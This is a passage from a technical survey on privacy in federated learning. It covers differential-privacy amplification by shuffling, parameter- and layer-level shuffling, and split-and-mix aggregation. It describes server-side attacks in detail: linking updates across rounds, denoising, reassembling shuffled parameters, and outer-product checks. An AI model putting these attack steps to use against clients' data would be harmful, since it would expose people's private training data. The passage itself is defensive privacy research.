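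The server cannot use the attendance list to tell apart ten hospitals that take part in every round, because all ten fit every chain. But if a computer failure causes one of them to miss a week, the chain with a gap in that week is very probably that hospital's.

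## What local noise adds and when shuffling amplifies it

In the shuffle model, the privacy guarantee comes from noise that each client adds to its own message, and shuffling strengthens it. As Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026) point out in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, a shuffler that only permutes noise-free messages can't provide differential privacy, because it hides nothing from an attacker who knows everyone else's data.

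The gain can be large. If 10,000 clients each add noise at level ε0 = 1, the shuffled list has a guarantee of ε = 0.2 or better. But the gain shrinks quickly when there are few clients or the noise is weak, and both are common in federated learning.

### Random answers as cover

Suppose 1,000 clients answer a yes-or-no question, and each tells the truth with probability 3/4, so that ε0 is about 1.1. This is the same as each client tossing a fair coin, telling the truth on heads and answering at random on tails. About half the answers are then random and can help hide the others.

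Suppose also that the attacker knows the true answer of everyone except the target. Without a shuffler, a "yes" from the target triples the odds that the truth is "yes". With a shuffler, the attacker sees only the total number of yeses. The target's true answer shifts the expected total by 0.5, while chance makes the total vary with a standard deviation of about 14. A total one standard deviation above the expected value raises the odds that the truth is "yes" by only about 4%. Very lopsided totals reveal more, but they are rare, and δ allows for them.

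Cheu, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, proved a bound for this yes-or-no case. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, proved one for any kind of message, provided the noise gives each message level ε0:

ε ≤ ε₁ √(2n ln(1/δ)) + n ε₁ (e^ε₁ − 1), where ε₁ = 2e^(2ε0) (e^ε0 − 1)/n.

This formula is often too loose to be useful. For 10,000 clients with ε0 = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 1.28, which is worse than the guarantee the clients had before shuffling. With a million clients, ε falls to 0.12.

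Later proofs mainly improved how the bound depends on ε0. All of these bounds fall as 1/√n, but for ε0 above 1, Erlingsson and colleagues' bound grows like e^(3ε0). Balle, Bell, Gascón and Nissim reduced this to e^ε0 in 2019. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) improved it to e^(ε0/2), the best possible rate, which Cheu and colleagues had already proved for yes-or-no answers. At ε0 = 4, these three factors are about 163,000, 55 and 7.

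### Hiding among clones

The proof by Feldman and colleagues extends the coin-toss argument to messages of any kind. Let R(x) be the noisy message of a client with data x, and suppose the attacker wants to know whether the target's data are x₀ or x₁. Local differential privacy means that a client with any other data x sends each possible message at least e^(−ε0) times as often as a client with x₀ does, and the same is true for x₁. The distribution of R(x) can therefore be split into three parts:

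R(x) = ½e^(−ε0) · R(x₀) + ½e^(−ε0) · R(x₁) + (1 − e^(−ε0)) · L(x),

where L(x) is whatever is left over. Each of the other clients thus behaves as if it sometimes ignored its own data. With probability e^(−ε0), it sends a clone, which is a message drawn exactly as the target's would be if the target held x₀ or x₁, with equal chances of each.

To be safe, the proof assumes an attacker with more information than a real server has. This attacker knows how many messages are of the x₀ kind and how many of the x₁ kind, including the target's own. If these counts are a and b, the odds of x₀ against x₁ change by a factor of exactly a/b. With 10,000 clients and ε0 = 1, there are about 3,680 messages of these two kinds, and a split of 1,870 to 1,810 changes the odds by 3%. A further step uses the overlap between R(x₀) and R(x₁) to bring the factor even closer to 1.

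The expected number of clones is about n · e^(−ε0). With 10,000 clients, that is about 3,680 clones at ε0 = 1, 183 at ε0 = 4, and 3 at ε0 = 8.

### The formula and its range

From this argument Feldman and colleagues derived the bound

ε ≤ ln( 1 + (e^ε0 − 1)/(e^ε0 + 1) · [ 8√(e^ε0 ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε0/n ] ),

which holds if ε0 ≤ ln(n / (16 ln(2/δ))). The condition amounts to a minimum number of clones. At δ = 10⁻⁵, n · e^(−ε0) has to be at least 195.

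A second paper, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, clones only the part of the messages in which x₀ and x₁ differ. This yields up to twice as many clones and a smaller bound:

ε ≤ ln( 1 + (e^ε0 − 1) · [ 4√(2 ln(4/δ))/√((e^ε0 + 1)n) + 4/n ] ),

for ε0 ≤ ln(n/(8 ln(2/δ)) − 1). The proof later turned out to contain an error. In a correction, Feldman and colleagues limit the formula to a restricted class of noise mechanisms, which includes the yes-or-no answers above. They conjecture that it holds for all mechanisms but leave this open. The 2020 formula is not affected.

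The table gives the values of both formulas at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column gives approximate values computed from the distribution of the clone counts in the 2020 proof, without the simplifications that lead to a formula.

| Clients in the round | ε0 | 2020 formula | 2022 formula | From the clone counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | does not apply | does not apply | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
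| 10,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 4 | does not apply | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

With 100 clients, neither formula gives any amplification, because both conditions require at least 196 clients for any positive ε0. The clone counts show that shuffling still helps somewhat at ε0 = 1. At ε0 = 4, 100 clients would produce fewer than two clones on average, so a client would have almost nothing to hide among.

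Numerical accounting, as in the table's last column, can also use the details of a particular noise mechanism. Two mechanisms with the same ε0 may provide different amounts of cover, but the clone argument gives them the same bound. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*, calculate the bound from everything that a mechanism's possible message distributions have in common. They prove that no other way of splitting the distributions gives a better bound. Their values of ε are at least 10% lower than earlier ones, and up to 50% lower when ε0 is large and n is small. These values nearly match the lower bounds, so better proofs could reduce them only slightly for these mechanisms.

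### Finding a noisy message

Local noise also limits the server's chance of matching a message to its sender to e^ε0/n, a bound Su and colleagues proved in their study of re-identification. A short proof uses the clones. Each of the other n − 1 clients sends, with probability p = e^(−ε0), a message drawn from the same distribution as the target's. If X clients do so, even an attacker who could recognise these messages would have to choose among X + 1 equally likely candidates. The attacker's average chance of choosing correctly is then (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/(np), which is less than 1/(np), or e^ε0/n.

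With 1,000 clients, a server guessing blindly would name the sender of an update correctly 0.1% of the time. The bound on its success rate is 0.27% at ε0 = 1 and 5.5% at ε0 = 4, so it would nearly always fail. At ε0 = 8, the bound is 298%, which is no limit because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The exact average in the proof is lower, but it still allows the server to succeed 85% of the time. The bound stops being useful once ε0 exceeds ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 clients and 2.3 for ten hospitals.

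Finding a noisy message is also less harmful than finding a noise-free one. Su and colleagues show that the shuffled list shares at most 2ε0 nats of mutual information with the message's position, however many clients there are. For the client's data, the limit is about (e^ε0 − 1)/(2n), even if the attacker knows everyone else's data. With 1,000 clients and ε0 = 1, the list reveals at most 2 of the 6.9 nats of uncertainty about the position. It reveals at most 0.0009 nats about the data, compared with the 0.69 nats of uncertainty in an unknown yes-or-no answer. The server may therefore narrow down which message the target sent and still learn almost nothing about the target. At ε0 = 8, the limit for the data rises to about 1.5 nats, which is more than the uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer.

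### Many rounds

Differential privacy handles repeated use of the same data through composition, which gives one guarantee for all the results together. If the server receives a shuffled list in each of T rounds, the combined guarantee covers anything it can calculate from the T lists, including links between updates. Linking every update correctly may help the server learn more, but not more than the combined guarantee allows. The accounting in *LDP-FL* does not allow for linking because it relies on the server being unable to link updates.

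Each round's model comes from the previous round's updates, so later messages depend on earlier ones. The guarantee also has to hold under this dependence, and the proofs by Feldman and colleagues cover this case.

The total ε grows with the number of rounds. If 10,000 clients all take part in each of 100 rounds, with ε0 = 1 per round, the simplest bound on one client's total ε without shuffling is 100. With shuffling, the 2022 formula gives 0.17 per round, which adds up to 17. Tracking the clone counts through all 100 rounds gives a total of only about 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because evidence that favours x₀ in one round often favours x₁ in another. After 1,000 rounds, this total is about 1.9.

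Feldman and colleagues do this accounting with Rényi differential privacy, a version of the definition that bounds an average of the likelihood ratio and in which losses from different rounds add up. They show that the privacy loss per round is proportional to e^ε0/n when ε0 is above 1. Girgis and colleagues had earlier proved an upper bound proportional to e^(2ε0)/n and a lower bound on the order of e^ε0/n, so the new rate can't be improved. Raising ε0 by 1 therefore increases the total privacy loss as much as training for 2.7 times as many rounds.

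In all these formulas, n is the number of clients in the round, not in the whole population. A service that picks 1,000 of its ten million phones for each round gets the amplification for n = 1,000. A phone that takes part only once has privacy loss from only that round. Hospitals get less amplification because there are fewer of them in each round, and they lose more privacy because each one takes part in many rounds.

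### Noise against the linking attack

Xu and colleagues tested whether noise stops their attack, which had linked every newsgroup update correctly without it. Each client trained with DP-SGD, a standard method that limits gradients to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C and to a multiplier σ. The table gives the purity of the one-to-one matching for 20 clients over ten rounds, where random linking scores 0.206.

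| Data | C | Shortening only | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 50 | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.220 | 0.205 |
| Newsgroups | 100 | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Dialogues | 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.295 |
| Dialogues | 100 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.240 | 0.225 |

The three noise levels correspond to ε of 10.9, 2.2 and 0.9 for the newsgroups and 12.7, 3.1 and 1.4 for the dialogues. Noise at σ = 1 reduced linking almost to chance on the newsgroups.

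The results for the dialogues are less reassuring. Without shortening or noise, their purity was only 0.500. Shortening the gradients to a length of 50 raised it to 1.000, perhaps because a few texts with very long gradients had been dominating the updates and obscuring each speaker's pattern. Even with noise added at ε = 3.1, the server could link the speakers far better than it could without shortening or noise.

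ε is also a poor predictor of how well the attack works. At σ = 0.5, the newsgroup clients have the same ε, and so the same formal guarantee, whether C is 50 or 100, but purity is 0.685 at C = 50 and 0.215 at C = 100. Raising C increases the noise but doesn't change gradients that were already shorter than C, so the noise hides more of the fingerprint.

This is possible because ε here limits what an update reveals about a single record, not about the whole client. Each client runs DP-SGD on its own dataset, and Xu and colleagues recommend setting δ below one over the number of records in that dataset. For a client's 512 newsgroup texts together, a record-level ε of 2.2 allows the probability of an update to change by a factor of more than e^1100. The drop in purity is therefore only an experimental result against one attack, and a better attack might undo it.

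The noise also made training about twelve times slower at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, because the model needed about three times as many iterations to converge and each epoch took four times as long. The model still reached what Xu and colleagues call reasonable performance, but at σ = 1.5 it began to diverge after 500 epochs.

### A server that removes noise

Xu and colleagues let the server compare the noisy updates as they arrived. Riya and colleagues tested a server that first tries to remove the noise. In their system, clients choose their own privacy levels, and the server knows the level of each update so that it can give less weight to the noisier ones. The attack has three steps:

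1. The server computes gradients on old data from a similar source, adds noise at each privacy level, and trains a neural network to recover the original gradient from the noisy one.
2. It runs each update it receives through this denoiser, together with the update's privacy level.
3. It links each cleaned update to the most similar one from other rounds.

Real gradients have regular patterns, while the added noise is independent in every entry. A network trained on many gradients can therefore learn which patterns are likely and remove some of what does not fit. The server does not need the clients' data or their noise-free updates to do this.

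With privacy levels between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8 per round, denoising raised the average cosine between a received update and the true one from 0.12 to 0.45, and linking accuracy from 0.18 to 0.76. A server can miss most links with a simple comparison but find most of them after denoising, so a simple attack's poor results are weak evidence that the noise is sufficient.

The server's accuracy in linking updates depended heavily on the data. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs, it linked updates correctly 42% of the time without a shuffler and 31% of the time with one. When all clients had the same mix of pictures, its accuracy fell to about 5%, no better than guessing. The denoiser can only recover a fingerprint that was in the update before the client added noise.

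Riya and colleagues also trained a second model to infer what type of client had sent an update, such as a household that uses most of its electricity by day or by night. This model was right 78% of the time on noisy updates without a shuffler and 69% of the time with one. Its accuracy depended strongly on the privacy level.

| Privacy level of the client | Noise only | Noise and shuffling |
|---|---|---|
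| ε up to 1 | 41% | 38% |
| ε above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 55% |
| ε above 4 | 81% | 72% |

For the same test, Riya and colleagues describe success rates of 32% to 36% as near random. By that standard, strong noise nearly defeated the attack, and shuffling added little at any noise level. Clients that chose weak noise were much more exposed.

### Why the attacks don't contradict the theorem

A denoiser can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers anything the server might calculate from the messages. An attack can succeed only within the guarantee's limit, but that limit is loose at ε = 8, where a single message can change the server's odds by a factor of up to 2,981.

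Shuffling could not have strengthened these guarantees much, because both experiments with noise had only 20 updates in a round. Even at ε0 = 1, 20 clients produce only about seven clones on average, and about one round in 6,000 has none. That is much more often than δ = 10⁻⁵ permits, so the clone argument leaves ε at practically 1. At ε0 = 8, there is on average less than one clone in 150 rounds.

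In the experiment by Riya and colleagues, shuffling hid each update among even fewer other updates, because the server saw each update's privacy level and could separate the updates by level. If the 20 clients were spread evenly over the five levels, each level had four clients. The amplification theorem for shuffled messages assumes that all clients use the same noise mechanism, which is true here only for clients at the same level.

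The noise in both experiments also seems to have been too weak to protect a whole client. Xu and colleagues' guarantee explicitly covers single records. Riya and colleagues call theirs local, but they set the noise with the standard DP-SGD method, which normally protects single records too. The cosine of 0.12 before denoising also suggests this, because noise strong enough to protect a whole update with 10,000 entries would have kept the cosine below 0.02 even at ε = 8.

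Both experiments also used Gaussian noise, which the theorem does not cover because it has no finite ε0. The ratio between the densities of two shifted Gaussians grows without limit in the tails, so no factor e^ε0 bounds it everywhere. The 2020 paper by Feldman and colleagues extends the theorem to noise with a small failure probability δ0, but this extension adds about n · δ0 to the final δ. With 10,000 clients and δ0 = 10⁻⁵, that is 0.1, which is far too large.

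Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, avoid ε0 altogether. They describe each noise mechanism by a number χ, the shuffle index, which depends on how much the likelihood ratio between two possible inputs varies over the cover messages. A larger χ means better cover. For large n and a δ of around 1/n, the guarantee after shuffling is roughly

ε ≈ (1/χ) · √(ln n / n).

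With χ = 1 and 10,000 clients, this is about 0.03. They also provide an algorithm that calculates the guarantee for a given number of clients, with a controlled error. Gaussian noise can therefore benefit from shuffling, as other noise does. But the formula is for large numbers of clients, and it would not give 20 hospitals a strong guarantee.

### The cost of noise in long updates

A guarantee that covers a whole update requires far more noise than these experiments used. Suppose each client shortens its update to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise to protect all its data at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Two updates can differ by a length of up to 2, and hiding that difference takes noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5 in every entry. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of entries, so for the small image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters it is about 9,600, compared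 with 1 for the update.

Averaging over n clients divides the length of the noise by √n. With 10,000 clients, the noise still has a length of 96, while the average of the true updates has a length of at most 1. Bringing the noise down to 1 would take about 93 million clients, or 2.4 million at ε = 8.

A trusted server could instead add the noise once, after averaging, and for the same ε = 1 with 10,000 clients, that noise would have a length of about 0.96. Shuffling can help close the gap between local noise and this figure, because each client can add less noise when its update is hidden among the others.

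*Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026), a second paper by Takagi and Liew, compares shuffled averages with averages to which a trusted server adds Gaussian noise. If the server's noise has a standard deviation of σ/√n in each entry of the average, the expected squared error is dσ²/n for vectors with d entries. Takagi and Liew prove that, in the limit of many clients, no unbiased method in which each client sends one shuffled message can have a lower worst-case error for the same privacy. They also construct a method whose error is higher only by a factor that approaches 1 as σ grows. Each client sometimes sends pure noise centred on zero and otherwise sends its vector with Gaussian noise. The pure noise helps hide the real vectors, much like the random answers in the yes-or-no survey.

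Adding a shuffler can change which noise mechanism is best. PrivUnit is optimal for averaging vectors under local differential privacy alone, but with shuffling it falls short of the limit by a constant factor when the vectors are long. A system that chooses its noise for the local guarantee and then adds a shuffler may therefore lose accuracy for no benefit.

This result helps when there are many clients, but the squared error still grows in proportion to d, so longer updates still have more error. The result also applies only when privacy in each round is very strong, with ε shrinking roughly like √(ln n / n). Even if shuffling matched the trusted server exactly at ε = 1, the noise in the average of 10,000 updates from the image classifier would be about as long as the longest possible signal. With 20 clients, it would be about 480 times as long.

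Training fewer parameters reduces the noise much more directly. If clients updated only 100 parameters and kept the rest of the model fixed, the same local guarantee would require noise of length 75 instead of 9,600. Averaging over 10,000 clients would reduce it to 0.75, even without a shuffler.

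## Shuffling layers and single parameters instead of whole updates

Local noise hides a fingerprint by changing the numbers in an update, which makes the model less accurate. A shuffler can instead keep the numbers unchanged and split each update into pieces, such as layers or single parameters. For each position in the model, it shuffles the clients' pieces separately. The server still receives every number the clients sent, but without a record of which pieces came from the same update.

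Shuffling layers or single parameters separately targets the main weakness of long updates. In the earlier example with Gaussian entries, a single entry identified its sender barely better than a coin toss, but 10,000 entries together almost always identified the target. If the server can't tell which entries came from the same client, it can't easily combine their evidence.

### Three clients and four parameters

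Suppose a model has two layers with two parameters each. The table shows three clients' updates, in hundredths and with a semicolon between the layers, and what the server might receive.

| Row | Sent by the clients | Whole updates shuffled | Layers shuffled | Parameters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: (1, 4; 9, 2) | (3, 0; 1, 5) | (3, 0; 9, 2) | (2, 4; 1, 8) |
| 2 | B: (3, 0; 1, 5) | (2, 5; 2, 8) | (1, 4; 2, 8) | (1, 0; 9, 5) |
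| 3 | C: (2, 5; 2, 8) | (1, 4; 9, 2) | (2, 5; 1, 5) | (3, 5; 2, 2) |
| Average | (2, 3; 4, 5) | (2, 3; 4, 5) | (2, 3; 4, 5) | (2, 3; 4, 5) |

When the shuffler moves whole updates, each row is still one client's complete update. When it moves layers, the first row combines B's first layer with A's second layer. When it moves single parameters, the first row contains parameters from C, A, B and C, in that order.

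The average stays the same because the server computes it one parameter at a time, and each parameter keeps the same three values. The values of the third parameter, for example, always add up to 12. Clients with different amounts of data can still multiply their updates by their number of examples before shuffling. The median of each parameter also stays the same. But Krum no longer works, because it compares whole updates to find sabotaged ones, so the operator loses one of the main reasons to prefer a shuffler to secure aggregation.

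Each piece needs its own random permutation. If the shuffler used one permutation for all parameters, it would in effect be shuffling whole updates again, and Athanasiou and colleagues point out that a single unusual value could then reveal a client's place in every list.

### From split reports to split updates

The idea of fragments goes back to Prochlo, which cut viewing histories into short runs. *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) worked out the theory for statistical reports. A client sends each attribute of its record, such as age or gender, as a separate message, and the system shuffles the messages about each attribute independently. For counting items from a long list, the paper proved that the privacy loss after shuffling grows with e^(ε0/2), whereas its general bound for unsplit reports grew with e^ε0. The clone argument later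 established the e^(ε0/2) rate for unsplit reports too.

These results don't show that splitting protects an ordinary update. Every fragment in the theorems carries local noise. The counting example also encodes a client's item as a list of zeros with a single one. Changing the item therefore changes only two entries, whereas changing the training data can change every entry of an update. When Erlingsson and colleagues trained neural networks, they shuffled whole noisy gradients without splitting them.

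*LDP-FL* had applied shuffling to single parameters by July 2020. Each client adds noise to every weight, labels it with its position in the network and sends it after a random delay, so weights from many clients arrive mixed together. *FLAME* (2020) also adds noise to each parameter, but its basic protocol applies one permutation to whole messages. Athanasiou and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, as far as they knew, nobody had explored parameter-level shuffling in federated learning. *LDP-FL* is a clear precedent, although it uses anonymous connections and random delays instead of a separate shuffler.

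*LDP-FL* also argues that noise at level ε for each weight is enough, because the server cannot tell which weights came from the same client. This is wrong for the same reason as its argument about rounds. An attacker who wants to know which of two updates the target sent can compare both with the shuffled values of each weight, without finding the target's own values. Each weight gives faint evidence, but the evidence adds up over all the weights. With 10,000 clients, ε = 1 per weight and the 1,663,370 weights of the small image classifier, the guarantee for a whole update can be as weak as ε ≈ 150 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This is the worst case, in which the two updates differ as much as possible in every weight.

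### Mixing layers

*MixNN* (Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues, 2021) proposed shuffling whole layers without adding noise. A proxy in a trusted execution environment decrypts the updates and sorts their layers into separate lists, then builds each outgoing update by drawing one layer at random from each list. The proof that the average stays the same assumes that the proxy waits for every client in the round.

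*MixNN* tests its proxy against a server that tries to infer a private attribute. The server trains reference models on data from people whose attribute it knows, then checks which reference model's direction each update most resembles. In one test, 20 clients belonged to three groups that preferred different kinds of pictures. Without mixing, the server identified the right group every time after four rounds, but with mixing it was right about a third of the time, no better than chance. On two sets of motion data from phones, mixing reduced the server's accuracy in guessing a person's gender from 80% and 94% to about 50%. The 2022 conference version, by Lebrun and colleagues, also reports that mixing reduced membership inference.

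These tests don't challenge the defence enough, because the server's attack treats each mixed update as if it came from one person. An update that combines the first layer of a man's update with the last layer of a woman's has no single correct gender to infer. An attack designed for mixed updates would examine each layer separately.

Boutet and colleagues consider a server that tries to reassemble the updates. They argue that this would be difficult because every participant has at least a few others with very similar gradients. But if people with similar gradients tend to share the private attribute, mixing up their gradients won't hide it from the server.

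Athanasiou and colleagues found a way to attack shuffled layers without reassembling the whole update. They use only the last layer, which tends to be the most revealing one in an image classifier. The server works through these steps:

1. It averages all the earlier layers, which it can do exactly despite the shuffle.
2. It builds one model for each client in the round by adding each of the last layers it received to this average.
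3. It measures each model's accuracy on the target's shadow dataset and assigns the best last layer to the target.

With ten clients, the server tests ten models, the same number as for whole updates. It can then run source inference on the models it has built. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven data (α = 0.1), source inference succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 78% when the shuffler moved whole updates and 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, shuffling layers lowered the success rate only from 45% to 42%, and on the synthetic table from 39% to 37%.

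The larger drop on CIFAR-100 may be due to the deeper network used there, a ResNet-18, whose earlier layers may also have adapted closely to each client's data. Averaging those layers removes that part of the fingerprint. In the smaller networks, nearly all the information the attack uses seems to be in the last layer, so shuffling layers gives little protection.

### Choosing one parameter at a time

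When the shuffler moves single parameters, the server no longer receives a client's last layer intact. In the attack by Athanasiou and colleagues, the server starts from the average model and goes through the parameters of its last layer in turn. For each one, it tries every value it received, measures the model's accuracy on the shadow dataset, and keeps the best value. It leaves the earlier layers at their averages.

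The CIFAR-10 network has 940,362 parameters, but only 1,290 are in the last layer, so with ten clients the server tests 12,900 models. Testing them on 250 shadow pictures takes about 3.2 million predictions. Including training, each data point in the experiments took about 40 hours on a server with two graphics cards, compared with two hours for the attacks on whole updates and layers.

Parameter shuffling gave clearly better protection. At α = 0.1, it lowered the success rate of source inference on CIFAR-10 from about 50% to 28%, still nearly three times the 10% for random guessing. Athanasiou and colleagues varied the shadow dataset in separate runs.

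| Shadow dataset (CIFAR-10) | Layers shuffled | Parameters shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the target's data | 42% | 27% |
| 1% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 16% |
| 5%, pictures upside down | 25% | 19% |
| 5%, colours strongly changed | 16% | 12% |

As with whole updates, comparing losses instead of accuracy would break many ties, since changing one parameter will often leave the accuracy on 250 pictures the same. But the value that gives the lowest loss on the shadow dataset still may not be the target's own. Changing one parameter has such a small effect that the loss changes almost in proportion to the change, so the best value will usually be the largest or smallest one received. The server ends up with a model that suits data like the target's but may be quite different from the model the target sent.

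This makes the 28% hard to interpret, because some of the success may come from the shadow dataset itself. A server with such samples from all ten clients could ignore the updates and attribute each picture to the client that holds the most pictures of that class. At α = 0.1, two pictures of the same class belong to the same client 55% of the time. The largest client's average share of a class can't be smaller than that, so this server would be right at least 55% of the time. Athanasiou and colleagues give the server a sample from the target only, but they report no test in which it uses the sample without the updates, so it is unclear how much the shuffled parameters themselves reveal.

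### Groups with the same noise

In the system that Riya and colleagues attacked with their denoiser, clients choose their own noise levels, and the server gives noisier updates less weight. This is a problem for ordinary parameter shuffling. If the shuffler combined a nearly noise-free value with very noisy ones in the same row, the server would no longer know how much weight to give the row. Their defence, IntraShuffler, therefore shuffles parameters only within groups of clients:

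1. It puts clients with the same privacy level ε in the same group.
2. If a group has fewer than a set minimum number of clients, it merges the group with the neighbour whose level is closest, and repeats this until every group is large enough.
3. For each parameter in each group, it draws a new permutation and shuffles the values.
4. It sends the shuffled values to the server with a label for the group's privacy level.

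All members of a group get the same weight, so the shuffle doesn't change the weighted sum. In a test that forecast electricity use in buildings, the model's error was 0.393 with groups and 0.518 when the shuffler mixed everyone together. On CIFAR-10, one model reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 74.6% when the shuffler moved whole updates.

When Riya and colleagues repeated their own attacks, replacing whole-update shuffling with IntraShuffler cut the server's accuracy in inferring a client's type from 69% to 33%. Clients with weak noise gained the most. For those with ε above 4, accuracy fell from 72% to 36%. Riya and colleagues call these results near random, which would fit three client types, since guessing would then be right a third of the time. But the only types they describe for the electricity data are households active by day and households active by night, and with two types,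 guessing would be right half the time.

Cutting updates into the smallest pieces also gave better protection on data from London households. The server inferred the type correctly 62% of the time when IntraShuffler shuffled layers and 28% when it shuffled single parameters.

Linking accuracy also fell close to chance in most of the tests. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the server linked 12% of updates correctly, compared with 31% under whole-update shuffling. Chance is 5% with 20 clients in a round, so the server still learns some information about the sender.

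The group label may explain this remainder, because it narrows down the possible senders. Erlingsson and colleagues warned in 2020 that a label the server can see is part of the message, so what it reveals adds to what the noisy report reveals. They accept labels for facts already public, such as a phone's language setting. But the clients that Riya and colleagues describe choose their privacy levels partly by how sensitive their data are, so the level itself could reveal something about the data.

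### What the number of combinations proves

Riya and colleagues also argue that nobody could put the updates back together. To rebuild one update from a group of n clients, the server must choose one of n values for each of the d parameters, which gives n^d possible updates. For four clients and 10,000 parameters, that is about 10^6021. There are even more ways, (n!)^d, to assign every value in the group to a client.

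The count is correct, and it rules out trying every combination, but the server doesn't need to do that if it can judge part of an answer before it has the rest. In the toy table, three clients and four parameters give 81 possible updates, but a server that settles one parameter at a time needs only 12 tests. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 10^1290 combinations, and Athanasiou and colleagues tested 12,900 models. The matching attack by Xu and colleagues also found the best of all possible pairings without trying each one.

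Riya and colleagues' better reply is that their server has no way to judge a partial answer. The one-at-a-time attack needs a sample that resembles the target's data, while their server has only older data from a similar source. The server would have to run each candidate through the denoiser and the model that infers client types, and neither can confirm that the values came from one client. Athanasiou and colleagues agree that their attack depends on knowing something about the target. Parameter shuffling still helps against a server that lacks such knowledge but could otherwise link whole updates across rounds.

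Even so, a server with no sample of anyone's data may sometimes have a way to check its guesses. The gradient of a linear layer for a single training example is an outer product, so its entries follow a strict pattern. Suppose A's gradient has the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10), and B's has the rows (8, 28) and (2, 7). After parameter shuffling, the server receives these values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
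|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 or 8 | 5 or 28 |
| Row 2 | 2 or 6 | 7 or 10 |

In any outer product, the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry equals the product of the other two. If the server starts with 3, only 5, 6 and 10 fit, because 3 × 10 = 5 × 6. The remaining values, 8, 28, 2 and 7, also fit together. The server can extend this to a larger layer one entry at a time, separating the two gradients without knowing anything about A's or B's data.

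This exact check works only for noise-free gradients of single examples. A gradient averaged over a batch has a looser pattern that is much harder to use, and the noise in IntraShuffler would break the equality. The example doesn't defeat IntraShuffler, but it shows that the system's protection has to come from the noise, the batches and the server's lack of knowledge rather than from the number of combinations.

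The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Athanasiou and colleagues studied noise-free updates and a server that has data like the target's, and found that source inference still succeeded well above chance after parameter shuffling. Riya and colleagues studied noisy updates and a server without such data, and found that the attacks they ran mostly failed. Riya and colleagues did not run the one-at-a-time attack on their system, so there is no direct evidence on how well shuffling protects noisy parameters from a server that has data like the target's.

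Their own attacks were also poorly suited to the defence. The denoiser had learned how the entries of intact gradients relate to each other, and parameter shuffling destroys those patterns. A better attack would start from the group's average, which the server can still compute exactly. For four clients with equal noise, the noise in the average is half as large as in one update. If all four are households that are active at night, their average should show it, however thoroughly the shuffler has mixed the parameters.

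### Small groups and values that stand out

The group average reveals more about each client when the group is small. In a group of two, it is half one client's update and half the other's, and the server has only two values to choose between for each parameter. A group of one gets no protection. Riya and colleagues acknowledge that groups of one could occur if every client chose a different privacy level. Their rule for merging groups would prevent this, but merged groups combine updates with different amounts of noise, so the model loses some of the accuracy that grouping was supposed to preserve. Ten hospitals with ten different privacy policies would have to choose in every round between leaving their updates unprotected and losing accuracy.

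Unusually large values are a problem even in larger groups. Suppose ten clients send noise-free updates with Gaussian entries, and one client's entries are typically ten times as large as the others' because it has multiplied them by a much larger number of examples. If the server takes the value with the largest magnitude for each parameter, it will pick that client's value about 85% of the time. It makes mistakes where the client's own value is close to zero, so the reassembled update has a cosine above 0.99 with the real one. The server needs no search or knowledge of the client to do this, and it can then link the reassembled update to other rounds as it could an update that was never split.

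Limiting all updates to the same length prevents this, as long as clients don't multiply them by the number of examples before sending them, but it doesn't help with rare words. In some models, each word has its own row of perhaps several hundred parameters, and only the rows for words in the batch get a non-zero gradient. If only one client in the round typed "clinic", every non-zero value in that row came from that client, and the server can reassemble the row immediately. Parameter shuffling may still hide which other words the client typed. To hide the row itself, clients have to add noise to the zeros as well, or keep the server from seeing the separate values.

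## Letting the server see only the sum of the updates

The server can compute the new model from the sum of the updates, without the separate values. If each client first splits its numbers into pieces that are meaningless on their own, a shuffler can deliver the sum without revealing anything readable about any one client.

### Random shares

*Cryptography from Anonymity* (Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, 2006) introduced the method known as split-and-mix. Each client splits its number into random shares that add up to it and sends each share through the shuffler as a separate message. The server adds up everything it receives. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number q, so only the remainder after division by q counts.

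Suppose three clients hold the values 4, 2 and 3 for one parameter, and q is 10. Each client picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its value modulo 10.

| Client | Value | Shares | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7, 9, 8 | 24, which leaves 4 |
| B | 2 | 5, 1, 6 | 12, which leaves 2 |
| C | 3 | 0, 4, 9 | 13, which leaves 3 |

The server might receive 9, 0, 6, 7, 4, 8, 1, 9 and 5. These add up to 49, and the last digit, 9, is the correct total. But the same nine numbers are consistent with different client values. Grouped as (0, 4, 9), (1, 5, 7) and (6, 8, 9), they would give every client a 3. Grouped as (0, 1, 8), (4, 7, 9) and (5, 6, 9), they would give the clients 9, 0 and 0.

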